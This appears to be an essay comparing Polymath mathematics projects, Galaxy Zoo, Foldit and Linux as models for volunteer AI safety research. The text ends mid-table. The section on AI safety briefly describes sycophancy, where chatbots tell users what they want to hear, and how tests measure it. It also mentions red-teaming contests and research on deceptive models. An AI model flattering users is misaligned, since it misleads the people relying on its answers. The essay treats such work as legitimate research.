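# Polymath projects, citizen science and open-source software as precedents for volunteer AI safety research

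## Three kinds of volunteer project, and volunteer work on AI safety

In volunteer research projects, people outside the usual research staff do part of the scientific or engineering work, mostly over the internet. Three kinds have a long public record. Mathematicians have proved theorems together in the comment sections of blogs. Members of the public have classified images and solved puzzles for scientists, which is called citizen science. Programmers have written open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. Volunteers now also work on AI safety, which is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, and methods from the older projects might help them.

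A volunteer is someone who contributes without a wage. The line between volunteer and paid work is not always clear, because some AI safety contests award prize money and companies employ many of the programmers who now work on Linux, the best-known open-source project.

### The precedents

On 27 January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible. He already accepted that crowds could handle certain jobs, such as searching for large prime numbers on thousands of idle computers. In *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes Gowers's harder question, whether a crowd could solve a problem "that does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks". Gowers was hopeful because a larger group is more likely to include someone who has the lucky idea, and because people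 know different things, so one participant may see at once that a step is false when another would have spent weeks on it. He asked contributors to post short comments, even half-formed ones, rather than go away for a fortnight to polish an argument alone. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reprints passages from a *Nature* article in which Gowers and Nielsen named Linux and Wikipedia as the inspiration.

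Gowers called the experiment the Polymath Project. Its first aim was to find a new proof of a special case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which says that any sufficiently dense collection of long strings of symbols must contain certain patterns. He opened the discussion on 1 February. Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and “Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers”* reports that a high-school teacher, a graduate student and four professors, from four countries, posted 24 comments in the first 24 hours. After 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 comments, and Gowers announced that he was confident they had a proof of the full theorem. The participants published under a shared pseudonym, D. H. J. Polymath, and linked to the whole discussion so that readers could see who had contributed what. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues,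 2021) counted between 57 and 199 contributors in each of five Polymath projects that ended in a published paper.

Citizen science is much older than the internet; American birdwatchers have held a Christmas count for over a century. In astronomy, Galaxy Zoo took the idea online in July 2007, when a team led by Chris Lintott at Oxford put images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey on a website. The survey's telescope had photographed nearly a million galaxies, far more than astronomers could sort by eye. The project's first paper, *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008), describes the volunteer's job. Newcomers read a short tutorial and classified 15 test galaxies, and anyone who got more than 11 right could start on the real images. Volunteers pressed one of six buttons for each image: elliptical, one of three kinds of spiral, merger, or "star or don't know". They most commonly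 made around 30 classifications each, though a few people made more than 100,000. The project produced a catalogue of galaxy shapes for other astronomers to use.

Lintott spoke on BBC radio on 11 July, and by the end of the next day more than 35,000 volunteers had made nearly 1.5 million classifications, according to *Galaxy Zoo* (Raddick, Bracey and colleagues, 2009), a study of the volunteers' motives. A graduate student on a related project had needed a week of doing nothing else to classify 50,000 galaxies. By 2019 the project's own team had published over 60 papers from the results, according to *Twelve Years of Galaxy Zoo* (Masters, 2019). The astronomers also turned the website into Zooniverse, a general platform where researchers in any field can set up a similar project. As of June 2026, Zooniverse had a billion classifications, more than 3 million volunteers and over 550 projects,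 according to its *One BILLION Classifications!* (2026). Its staff estimate that the work amounts to around 2,000 years of full-time effort, or roughly a minute per classification. Galaxy Zoo itself is still running, and in 200 days of 2025 its volunteers made almost a million classifications of galaxies seen by the James Webb Space Telescope, according to its *Almost 1 Million Classifications on GZ JWST!* (2025).

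Foldit, a computer game from 2008, requires more skill. Proteins are chains that fold into intricate shapes, which largely determine what they do. The biochemist David Baker at the University of Washington had been using volunteers' home computers to calculate these shapes, with a screensaver that displayed the protein as it folded. In *Protein designer David Baker*, an interview by Zhao and Wang (2020), he recalled that people began writing to him to say that the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better. He discussed the letters with a computer scientist on a hike, and the two came up with the idea of a game. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen, and the program scores each shape, mainly by its estimated energy, because proteins tend to settle into their lowest-energy state. Formal training seems to matter little. HHMI, an American funder of biomedical research, reported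 that the top five solo players whom Baker's team contacted had no more than high-school biochemistry.

Players now also repair flawed entries in the public archive of protein structures. Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, gave them 58 poor models to rework. In 43 cases, starting from the players' version improved the overall quality of the final structure. The fit to the original experimental data did not consistently improve or worsen, so the gain was mostly in chemical and physical plausibility.

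Linux is the oldest of these projects. Linus Torvalds started it as a hobby in 1991, when he was a student in Helsinki. It is an operating system, and its core, the kernel, shares a computer's processor, memory and devices among programs. Torvalds published the code and invited others to modify it for their own needs. People emailed him changes, and he added the ones he liked best. By 1994, according to Nielsen, the credits file listed 80 contributors. In 2007 and 2008, developers added an average of 4,300 lines a day and deleted 1,800, and by about 2010 the kernel had 13 million lines of code. Most contributions to open-source software are tiny, and the most common kind changes a single line, but Nielsen notes that the rarer large contributions account for most of the code.

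### Terms for comparing them

A few terms help describe how these projects differ. The first three come from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's account of why large groups of unpaid people can produce complex things.

Modularity is how far organisers can split a project into parts that people can work on independently. Galaxy Zoo is extremely modular, since volunteers can classify each galaxy without knowing anything about the previous one, while Gowers deliberately chose a problem with no obvious way to divide it. Granularity is the time and effort that the smallest useful contribution takes. On Zooniverse, that contribution takes about a minute, and in open-source software it can be one corrected line.

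Integration is the work of checking contributions and fitting them into one result. It is easy to overlook because it falls on different people in different projects. A computer can add up volunteers' votes on how to classify a galaxy. Anyone who wanted to follow the first Polymath discussion had to read 170,000 words. In open-source software, much of the work falls on maintainers, who have the authority to accept or reject changes. Torvalds was the first maintainer of Linux.

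Redundancy means having several people judge the same item independently, so that the majority can outvote one person's error. Galaxy Zoo collected an average of 38 classifications per galaxy in its first phase. This much redundancy is practical only for very small tasks, and would be impractical for writing a piece of the Linux kernel.

### What AI safety research consists of

AI safety research covers both harm that an AI system's developers did not intend and harm from people who misuse it. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The work ranges from experiments to something close to philosophy, as three projects from AI Safety Camp, a volunteer programme, illustrate.

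Jan Batzner's project was an empirical study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they seem to want to hear. In a simple test, researchers ask a model a factual question, ask it again with a hint that the user believes a wrong answer, and count how often the model changes its answer. Batzner's team set out to review the existing tests and design better ones.

Kola Ayonrinde led a project in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express each list as a combination of a few "features", hoping that each feature will match one recognisable concept. Ayonrinde complained that existing autoencoders missed too much of what the model was doing. This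 work requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders generally do it on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect.

The third example is conceptual. The tiling agents problem is to work out under what conditions an AI system that can rewrite its own code or build its successor will choose to keep the properties that made it safe. Abram Demski's project looked for mathematical conditions under which one agent could trust another enough for those properties to survive each round of changes. This kind of work may have no experiment to run, at least at first.

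### Volunteers in AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Part-time research programmes are the most organised form of this work. AI Safety Camp ran its tenth edition online from January to April 2025, with teams working for three months on projects chosen in advance. One of the non-technical projects was to write a growth strategy for PauseAI, a campaign for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. Two other projects still had no leader when applications opened.

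SPAR, a similar programme, pairs applicants with experienced researchers. SPAR's *Research Projects* lists 137 projects for spring 2026, with mentors from institutions including Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of California, Berkeley. These projects, too, cover a wide range of topics, including deceptive models, chip production monitoring, synthetic DNA screening and the legal status of AI systems. The number of projects gives only a loose idea of how many people take part.

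Other efforts require less time. Apart Research, a non-profit, organises weekend hackathons at which small teams attempt a research project and write it up. Programmers contribute to open code repositories such as Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for AI models. Gray Swan, a security company, pays prizes to the winners of its public red-teaming contests, in which participants try to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

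AISafety.com's *Volunteer projects* (2026) listed 38 projects seeking help in March 2026. Eighteen were active, 4 had paused, and 16 were ideas that still needed an owner. Most were websites, directories or publicity campaigns, and few were research like the three examples above. Even an active project could need people. For example, the Alignment Research Dataset, a regularly updated collection of writing on alignment, needed a new maintainer. These projects clearly did not lack ideas, but the list is weak evidence about the whole field because projects with enough people have little reason to advertise.

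### How anyone knows a contribution is good

Polymath projects, citizen science and open-source software all use volunteers, but they differ in what a contribution is, and even more in how anyone can tell a good one from a bad one. The fact that people with no training can map galaxies and improve protein structures therefore doesn't by itself show that they can help make AI safe.

In *Revisiting Citizen Science Through the Lens of Hybrid Intelligence*, Rafner, Gajdacz and colleagues (2021) distinguish optimisation tasks from annotation tasks. In optimisation tasks, a computer can score any proposed solution without further human input. Their example is Foldit. Annotation tasks, such as labelling images, have no objective answer to score against, so researchers rely on agreement among the participants. Galaxy Zoo works this way. Lintott and colleagues warned that people can agree on a wrong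 classification, so they compared the volunteers' results with those of professional astronomers.

Polymath and Linux fit neither description well. A mathematical argument is valid if each step follows, and other mathematicians can check this by reading it. A change to Linux has to work when it runs, but a maintainer must also decide whether including it would improve the kernel.

The AI safety examples are mixed in the same way, and often harder. A computer can score a sycophancy test in minutes, but the score doesn't show whether the test measures the kind of flattery that matters. With sparse autoencoders, the standard for judging results is in dispute, since Ayonrinde's team hoped to work out, among other things, what a "feature" is. Demski's problem could yield a theorem that others can verify line by line, but people could still disagree about whether its agents resemble any AI system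 that people will build.

The projects also differ in how much work they need from each volunteer. An AI Safety Camp team spends three months on a project, whereas a Zooniverse volunteer can be useful in a minute and then leave. Thirty-eight people can classify the same galaxy, but 38 teams are unlikely to repeat the same three-month project so that someone can compare their answers. Galaxy Zoo's success is therefore good evidence that an AI safety project made up of many small, similar judgements could work. It is almost no evidence that a project like Demski's could, and Polymath is a closer comparison for that.

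## Dividing a problem into parts: the Polymath projects

### Why volunteers can manage without managers

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy and sell each other's work. He answered that markets have costs, such as drawing up and enforcing contracts, and that people form firms when it is cheaper to have a manager direct the work. Free software fits neither model, because most contributors choose their tasks without a price or a boss to guide them. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, Benkler (2002) called this third way of organising work "peer production" and tried to explain why it works.

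Benkler's main argument is that volunteers can pick tasks that suit them because they know their own talents, experience and current enthusiasm, which are hard to write into a contract or report to a manager. Law firms, for example, pay new graduates similar starting salaries even though their ability and drive vary widely. Volunteers can also look beyond one employer's projects, and good matches become more likely as more people look through more tasks. Some people misjudge their own abilities, so Benkler added that a project needs a way to weed out bad contributions.

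Even a company can gain from this. Xerox used to expect its photocopier technicians to follow the manual. It then built a system where they could post problems the manual didn't cover and suggest fixes. Experienced colleagues reviewed the fixes. The technicians received credit by name but no extra pay.

Benkler thought that the usual objection to peer production, that people won't work for nothing, matters less as the number of contributors grows. If 15,000 people share a job of 5,000 hours, each gives 20 minutes, and mild curiosity is enough of a motive. The limits are then how well the job divides into modules, how small those modules are (their granularity), and how hard it is to integrate the contributions. In an early draft of the article, Benkler illustrated granularity with volunteers who proofread digital copies of old books. Project Gutenberg passed whole books, or at least chapters,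 from one proofreader to the next. A separate site, Distributed Proofreading, showed volunteers a single scanned page beside its text, and they proofread thousands of pages a month.

There is a limit to how small the pieces of a project can be, because each must be worth more than the effort of combining it with the rest. Benkler expected novels to be hard to divide this way. He also thought a project should offer pieces of different sizes, so that the most motivated contributors can take on more.

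Somebody also has to integrate the contributions. Benkler warned against letting whoever does this own the result, since contributors may then lose their reason to help. He described several ways to integrate contributions with less effort. Software can average many people's answers, as NASA's did when volunteers marked craters on Mars. Participants can review one another, as they did on the discussion site Slashdot, or hold each other to a shared norm, such as objectivity on Wikipedia. A few trusted people can also decide what goes in, as with Linux. If integration takes little enough effort, volunteers can do it themselves. Otherwise a public body can fund it, or a company that makes its money in some way other than owning the product.

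Books, maps and software have fairly obvious parts, but researchers may not know the parts of a problem until they have nearly solved it. Polymath8, which began in 2013, is a well-documented case of mathematicians finding the parts as they went along.

### Polymath8 and the gaps between primes

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but pairs that differ by only 2, such as 11 and 13 or 101 and 103, keep turning up. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. If H is the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often, the conjecture is that H = 2. Nobody had proved that H was finite until May 2013, when Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that it was at most 70 million.

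*The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014) gathers recollections from people who took part in the project or followed it. Zhang had not tried to find the smallest bound that his method could give, so other mathematicians began to look for it. Within a week, Mark Lewko pointed out that replacing one crude estimate would lower the bound to 63,374,611. A blog post by Scott Morrison brought it down to 59,470,640. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, decided to spend a few minutes on the problem and posted an even lower figure. More people joined in under Morrison's post, and the participants agreed to count it retroactively as the start of the eighth Polymath project.

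Zhang's proof relies on sets of numbers called admissible tuples. Adding 5 to each entry of the tuple (0, 2, 6), for example, gives 5, 7 and 11, which are all prime. The tuple (0, 2, 4) can't keep producing three primes as the added number n changes, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. A tuple is admissible if no prime rules it out in this way, meaning that for every prime p, the entries miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by p.

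Zhang showed that for any admissible tuple with k = 3,500,000 entries, infinitely many values of n produce at least two primes. Those two primes can't be further apart than the first and last entries of the tuple, so the tuple's width is an upper bound on H. Participants could therefore lower the bound either by improving the argument to work for a smaller k, since a tuple with fewer entries can be narrower, or by finding a narrower tuple for the same k.

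By the second week of June, the project had split into five groups. Zhang had used three types of estimate of how evenly primes are spread among sequences with a constant step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15. One group worked on Types I and II, which required long but fairly standard calculations, and another worked on Type III, which relied on deeper results from algebraic geometry. The combinatorics group combined all these estimates into a single statement about the distribution of primes. The sieve group derived a value of k from that statement, and the prime tuples group used computers to search for the narrowest admissible tuple with k entries.

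Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line. A better Type I estimate went to the combinatorics group, which produced a stronger statement about primes. The sieve group used that statement to get a smaller k, and the tuples group then found a narrower tuple and announced a new bound. For several weeks the figures improved daily.

| Stage, May to summer 2013 | k | Bound on H |
|---|---|---|
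| Zhang's proof | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Morrison's blog post | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 |
| First numerical improvement to k | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| Better choice of function in the sieve | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| After using a preprint by János Pintz | 26,024 | about 280,000 |
| End of June | below 1,000 | below 7,000 |
| End of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |

The division worked because each group needed very little from the others. The tuples group, for instance, needed only the value of k. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who was not an expert in this kind of number theory, joined because he saw that the search for narrow tuples was almost self-contained and suited algorithms he knew. By the end of June the participants had automated several hand-offs between groups. An online database recorded the narrowest known tuple for each k up to 5,000, and a few lines of code turned a new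 estimate into a new k.

People chose their own tasks, much as Benkler had described, and some help came from outside the original group. Thomas Engelsma, who had computed narrow tuples more than a decade earlier, opened his database to the project. Four mathematicians who had worked on similar estimates contributed a simpler and stronger approach to the Type III estimates. One of them, Philippe Michel, thought that without the project they would never have dared to publish such a technical improvement and would probably have forgotten about it.

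Writing up the proof was much harder to divide. The first draft of the paper ran to 163 pages, about three times the length of Zhang's. Wouter Castryck, from the tuples group, admitted that he did not understand every detail and found this uncomfortable for a co-author. Emmanuel Kowalski checked the whole text line by line and found one minor mathematical mistake, and the referees later found a few more slips. Kowalski warned that a similar paper could contain serious errors if each author knew only their own part and nobody like Tao guided them. In the later Equational Theories Project, software did this kind of checking.

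### What the participants credited, and what they missed

Many participants mentioned the appeal of the bound, a single number that anyone could follow and that showed at once whether an idea had helped. Tao found that people usually asked him for the latest value when he visited other universities. He also admitted enjoying the chance to hold a "world record", however briefly, after ten minutes' work.

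The work could be done in short bursts, so James Maynard, who joined for the second phase, could contribute while travelling. He also valued being able to post half-formed ideas. He wrote that some of his were "rather stupid in hindsight", but he thought posting them early was probably more useful than posting a polished version days later. This took some courage, because mistakes stayed online. Gergely Harcos posted several proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false. Some younger participants also doubted that the work would count towards their careers.

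Sutherland thought the project had also benefited from a famous problem, independent sub-problems and a leader with an overview of the whole project. He believed these were enough in this case but did not claim that every project needs them. All these accounts come from people who liked the project enough to write about it, so they are better evidence of what made it enjoyable than of what made it succeed.

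The group was also small, with "perhaps a dozen or two" active participants by Tao's estimate, though many more people were watching. The most important new idea after Zhang's came from Maynard, who had been reading the project's posts but had avoided working on anything too close to it because he didn't want to compete. He went back to his own idea from several months earlier and saw how to make it work. His new sieve method lowered the bound to 600 without using the estimates that three of the five groups had spent the summer on. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently, but without the same numerical results.

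The five groups had reduced Zhang's bound by a factor of about 15,000 by improving parts of his method. None of them had the job of looking for a different method that would make most of their tasks unnecessary. Any project that divides up its work early runs this risk, because the parts depend on a particular approach.

Maynard then joined the others for a second phase, Polymath8b. They cut the bound from 600 to about 300 by running a faster version of his code on more powerful computers. Further refinements brought it to 246 after about eight months.

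They also tried to find out how low the bound would go if a well-known unproved conjecture about the distribution of primes were true. Maynard's method gave 12 in that case. To do better, they had to raise a measure of the sieve's efficiency above 2. They raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951, but the bound stayed at 12. After several weeks they found a trick that raised it to 2.018. This gave a bound of 8, though they had to assume a stronger conjecture, and a similar effort later gave 6. Even in a project where progress was unusually easy to measure, small improvements could leave the result unchanged until someone had a new idea.

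### Polymath1 and the projects that stalled

Polymath1 was a single shared discussion made up of short comments, with nothing like this production line. The guidelines, quoted in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013), described the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress". The outline proof took about six weeks, but the formal write-up took closer to six months.

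Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur studied the Polymath1 discussion in *The polymath project* (2011). *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, a review of such studies by Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020), summarises what they found about dividing the work. Gowers led the search for a general proof while Tao led the calculation of exact values for small cases. Attempts to split either effort further mostly failed, apart from a reading group that Tao set up for background material. Polymath1 is therefore weak evidence that people can divide a hard problem into parts, and better evidence that a fairly small group of experts can think aloud together online.

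Other projects did less well. Polymath4 looked for a fast way to find large primes without relying on chance. It led to a published partial result, but the participants did not beat the fastest known method. Polymath7 worked on the hot spots conjecture for acute triangles but stalled. The conjecture is roughly that if someone heats a triangular metal plate unevenly and then insulates it, the hottest point will eventually move to the edge. The Polymath retrospective describes several projects that went this way, starting with promising ideas and plenty of participants, meeting obstacles that nobody could overcome, and then losing people's attention. A later paper did use some of the ideas from Polymath7.

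Pease and colleagues concluded that the unsuccessful projects failed because they lacked a mathematical breakthrough, rather than because of the format. They may be right about the immediate cause, but this is hard to test because nobody knows whether the same people would have found the breakthrough if they had worked differently.

The projects' starting points also mattered. Polymath8 began with a complete proof, so an improvement to any part of it could lower the bound. In Polymath1, mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true and were looking for a more elementary proof. Polymath4 and Polymath7 had no comparable starting point. These projects suggest that volunteers can divide the work more easily once someone has found a route to the answer, though four projects are too few to establish a rule. The tiling agents problem from AI Safety Camp seems closer to Polymath7, because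 it has no finished argument for volunteers to improve.

Groups have also done well at examining other people's finished arguments. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar claimed to have proved that P ≠ NP, a conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Mathematicians and computer scientists examined his argument on blogs and the Polymath wiki, and soon agreed that its errors probably could not be fixed.

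### Who contributed what

Estimates of how many people worked on Polymath1 depend on what counts as contributing. Gargiulo and colleagues found 118 people who had posted at least once by July 2009. Pease and colleagues put the number of active participants at fewer than 50. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* called the project "a bit of a disappointment" in this respect and counted only six central people, all professional mathematicians.

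In four of the five published projects that Gargiulo and colleagues examined, the most active 10% of participants wrote about 80% of the posts. In the fifth, Polymath4, the most active 20% wrote that share. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compared the research projects with the "mini-polymaths", in which people used the same format to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The research projects were dominated by a few people to a greater extent than the mini-polymaths were.

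Occasional participants may still have mattered. Gargiulo and colleagues found that a day with twice as many participants had about 2.75 times as many posts. The most active members also wrote more on days when more occasional participants took part. But an exciting development could have drawn in both groups, so this doesn't show that the occasional participants made the regulars more productive.

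To find out who brought in new ideas, the same researchers looked for posts that used different mathematical terms from earlier posts but shared terms with later ones. The most active members wrote more of these than expected in Polymath1, Polymath4 and Polymath8. In Polymath5 the least active members did, and in Polymath15 the group just below the most active did. This measure can detect that a post changed the subject of the conversation, but not whether the change helped anyone prove anything.

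Cranshaw and Kittur used a more direct measure for Polymath1, tracing which comments had led to the milestones that participants listed on the project's wiki. Gowers and Tao stood out as leaders, and possibly a third person. Some people wrote only a few comments, but those comments were very important. Seniority, estimated from citations, was not related to how much people wrote or how important their comments were. Nearly all the main contributors had joined very early, and the researchers thought the growing volume of technical discussion had kept later arrivals out. They recommended telling newcomers what to read, which tasks were open and what background they needed.

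Comments can be useful without being steps in the proof. Martin and Pease classified the 174 comments in the third mini-polymath, in which 27 people solved a problem in 74 minutes. Examples and counterexamples made up 33%, conjectures 20% and proof steps only 14%. The problem involved a rotating line called a "windmill". Several participants pictured a sail that extended in only one direction, and produced apparent counterexamples to the statement they were supposed to prove. These examples exposed the misunderstanding, and the group moved on.

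It is hard to tell which comments matter while the discussion is still going on. Kloumann and colleagues asked graduate students in applied mathematics to pick out the comments that Polymath participants had marked as highlights. The students did about as well as the researchers' best computer programs, and the task was hard for both. If highlights are this hard to spot, someone with enough expertise has to read almost everything, so combining the contributions takes a lot of work even when each comment takes only a few minutes to write.

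### CrowdMath: a version for students

The Polymath projects were open to everyone, but most people lacked the training to contribute. In 2016, MIT's PRIMES programme and the education company Art of Problem Solving launched CrowdMath, an adaptation for school and university students. Each year it posts a few unsolved problems on a public forum, mostly about graphs and other topics that need less background. Anyone can join without applying, and mentors guide the discussion.

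In *CROWDMATH*, Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues (2026) identified 164 new results in the discussions from 2016 to 2025. For each one, they collected the posts that contributed to it and labelled what each post did. In one thread from 2020, a participant offered an inequality from an earlier paper as a hint. The next post contained a question about whether the answer grew at a particular rate, and a third contained a proof that it did. Someone then asked about one of the constructions in the proof, and another participant explained it.

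Most results involved less collaboration than this. In 81 of the 164 cases, a single post contained all the labelled work. The median was two posts and the maximum was 25. In 16 cases somebody posted a proof with a significant error, and in 16 somebody found such an error. These figures may understate how much the students helped each other, because the dataset leaves out abandoned ideas and dead ends, some of which may have saved others time.

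The students' work was good enough to publish. Muckatira and colleagues linked 88 of the results to 12 papers, some in established journals such as the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. Output has ranged from 59 results in 2017 to 14 across 2023, 2024 and 2025. They did not report how many people took part each year, so it is unclear whether the programme lost participants or set harder problems. The mentors did an important part of the work before anyone posted, by choosing questions that were new but small enough for students to answer.

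## Giving everyone the same score: Foldit

Polymath8's participants could tell whether an idea had helped by whether it lowered the bound, and a lower bound, once proved, was exactly what they wanted. Foldit players also have a number to improve, but their score is only a computer's estimate of how good a protein model is, and they have often found ways to raise it without making a better protein.

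### How the game works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, with a backbone running its length and a side chain sticking out at each link. Foldit's score comes from Rosetta, a program from Baker's laboratory that estimates a shape's energy from the positions of its atoms. Rosetta adds up separate terms for factors such as hydrogen bonds, electrical forces, contact with water and atoms that are too close together. Foldit reverses the sign, so a lower energy becomes a higher score.

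A typical puzzle stays open for a week. Players start from a flawed model or an unfolded chain. They can drag parts of the protein by hand, pull two points together with virtual rubber bands, or freeze a section they like. They can also run automatic tools such as "shake", which searches for a better arrangement of the side chains, and "wiggle", which makes many small adjustments that lower the energy. The score updates as the protein moves, and leaderboards rank both individuals and teams. When the puzzle closes, scientists compare some of the best solutions with experimental data or make the proteins in a laboratory.

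Players can do all this without knowing biochemistry. The screen marks atoms that clash, empty spaces inside the protein, and water-repelling parts that are exposed when they should be buried. Koepnick and Haydon, who worked on the game's design puzzles, explained that the rules of molecular interaction are built into the software, which leaves players free to be creative. Players can see from the score immediately whether an attempt is an improvement, so they can learn by trial and error without needing an expert to judge each attempt.

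Foldit needs people because a computer can score shapes but can't try them all. Even a small protein can move in around 1,000 independent ways. An automatic search also tends to get stuck in a local minimum, a shape that any small change makes worse even though a very different shape would be better. People are more willing to make a model worse for a while if they can see where the change is leading.

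In 2010, Foldit's developers tested players on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. They compared the top-scoring player models with the best models from one of Rosetta's automated methods. The players did better on five proteins and about equally well on three. On the other two, the automated models were closer to the real structures but still basically wrong.

One of those puzzles began with two neighbouring strands swapped. To correct this, a player had to unravel much of the protein, which lowered the score. Only 8% of players made the swap, but the top-scoring model ended up about 1.4 ångströms from the real structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The automated method never got within 2 ångströms. Players had more trouble when they started from a completely unfolded chain.

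Players can also save a series of moves as a script, called a recipe, and share it. In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011) found that 721 players ran 5,488 recipes a total of 158,682 times in three and a half months. The most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, repeatedly weakened and restored the repulsion between atoms, so the protein squeezed together and then relaxed. Scientists in Baker's laboratory had independently developed a very similar method, Fast Relax, but had not yet published it.

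In tests on 62 proteins, Blue Fuse was more efficient than Rosetta's older published method but less efficient than Fast Relax. When the researchers rebuilt Fast Relax with the simplified tools available in the game, Blue Fuse did better than that version on runs under 200 seconds. Players ran Blue Fuse for about two minutes on average, so it suited the way they worked. The researchers found no recipe that could produce a top model by itself, so players still had to decide which one to use and when.

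### The monkey virus protease

Foldit's best-known success came after a mixed performance in CASP9, the 2010 round of a contest in which research groups predict protein structures before they are public. In *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease*, Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues (2011) reported that players did worse than the best methods on proteins whose close relatives had known structures. This was because players pursuing lower energies tended to move the outer parts of the chain away from the shapes found in the relatives.

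For proteins without known relatives, players started from models that Rosetta had already optimised with the same energy function. Almost any large change lowered the score, so they mostly made tiny adjustments to models that were wrong. The exception was a protein for which one of the five starting models was nearly right. Rosetta had ranked it fourth, but a team called the Void Crushers chose it and improved it into the best prediction any group made for that protein.

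The next major puzzle was a protease, an enzyme that cuts other proteins, from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Researchers had measured how crystals of the protease scattered X-rays, but for over a decade they could not work out its structure. X-ray measurements lack some of the information needed to locate the atoms. Researchers can often supply it by starting from a roughly correct model of the structure, a method called molecular replacement.

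They had tried this with the structures of related proteases, with a model of the same protein from a different kind of experiment, and with an automated Rosetta method that had a strong record on difficult cases. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011) explained why the related structures had failed. Those proteases work in pairs, but this one had crystallised as a single molecule, and a flap near its active site had a very different shape.

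This time the organisers chose starting models that scored poorly, so that players would not be stuck from the beginning. In three weeks, players produced over a million models. Three members of the Contenders team improved the same model in turn. The player spvincent corrected much of the overall shape, grabhorn improved the core, and mimi tucked in a loop that was out of place. The scientists then tested the top-scoring models against the X-ray data. Several of the Contenders' models were accurate enough, and within hours standard software showed that the solution was almost certainly correct. The researchers completed the structure a few days later.

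The Contenders came third on the leaderboard in Foldit's *Unsolved monkey virus protein* (2010), with 10,412 points to the Void Crushers' 10,550. The score helped the scientists cut a million models down to a number they could test, but they needed the X-ray data to find the right one.

### Contests with experts

Foldit's developers later let players build models inside an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the atoms probably are, calculated from X-ray data. At first the developers only displayed the map, and players ignored it because their usual strategies still did best on the leaderboard. Players began to use the map when the developers made agreement with it part of the score.

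*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues, 2016) describes a later contest to build a model of a yeast protein whose structure did not closely resemble any known one. The competitors were 469 Foldit players, two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automated programs. One of the main measures was R-free, which shows how well a model predicts a small part of the X-ray data that researchers did not use to refine it.

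On this measure the Foldit models did poorly at first. Foldit players had to include the whole chain, even floppy sections that hardly show up in the data, while the other competitors could leave them out. The organisers therefore removed the sections that the better crystallographer had omitted. The top Foldit model then had a slightly better R-free than the crystallographers' models and the fewest clashing atoms, and the organisers judged it the best overall. The correction was reasonable, but it relied on an expert's judgement of which parts of the protein could be modelled. One protein and two crystallographers are also too few to show that Foldit players generally beat experts.

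Khatib, Desfosses and colleagues later compared players' models with an expert microscopist's, using electron microscope images of four proteins, in *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* (2019). The players' models were mostly more physically plausible but fitted the images slightly less well. The players finished each model in less than 48 hours. The researchers argued that plausibility should take priority when images are this blurry. That view is reasonable, but it also favours Foldit's score.

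### When players optimise the score

Prediction puzzles have a right answer that scientists may eventually discover. In design puzzles, players invent a protein, choosing both its shape and its amino acids. *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues, 2019) describes several rounds in which players found weaknesses in the score and the scientists tried to fix them.

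Many of the first top-scoring designs were long, straight helices. They had very low energies because a helix forms many hydrogen bonds and does not have to bend. But they had no core, the tightly packed interior that holds a protein in one shape. For a design to work, its intended shape must have a lower energy than every other shape the chain could take. The score measured only the energy of the intended shape, and checking all the alternatives would have been impossible.

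Players found other tricks. Some used very large side chains, which gained points for contact with other atoms even when loosely packed. Others filled the core with the two smallest amino acids, glycine and alanine, so that parts of the backbone could pack closely together. Such a core scored well but was likely to keep shifting between several arrangements.

The scientists added three rules. A minimum share of each design's amino acids, for example 30%, had to be buried away from water. Designs could not use glycine or alanine in helices or strands, and they lost points for large side chains that made too few contacts. After this, the top designs were compact, and 6 of the first 12 folded properly in laboratory tests.

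All of these designs were bundles of three or four helices. Competitive players had learned that other shapes scored lower and had stopped trying them. The scientists therefore limited helices to half of each protein, and players produced a wide variety of new shapes that looked as good as experts' designs. But only 4 of the 37 that the scientists tested folded properly.

Many designs had backbones bent into strained positions, and Rosetta was underestimating how much energy this strain adds. Its professional users had not noticed because they usually built models from fragments of natural proteins, which rarely have such bends. The scientists increased the penalty for strain, restricted players to 19 unstrained types of turn, and added tools that made strain easier to see and avoid. The success rate rose from 11% to 47%.

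| Designs tested | Number tested | Number that folded |
|---|---|---|
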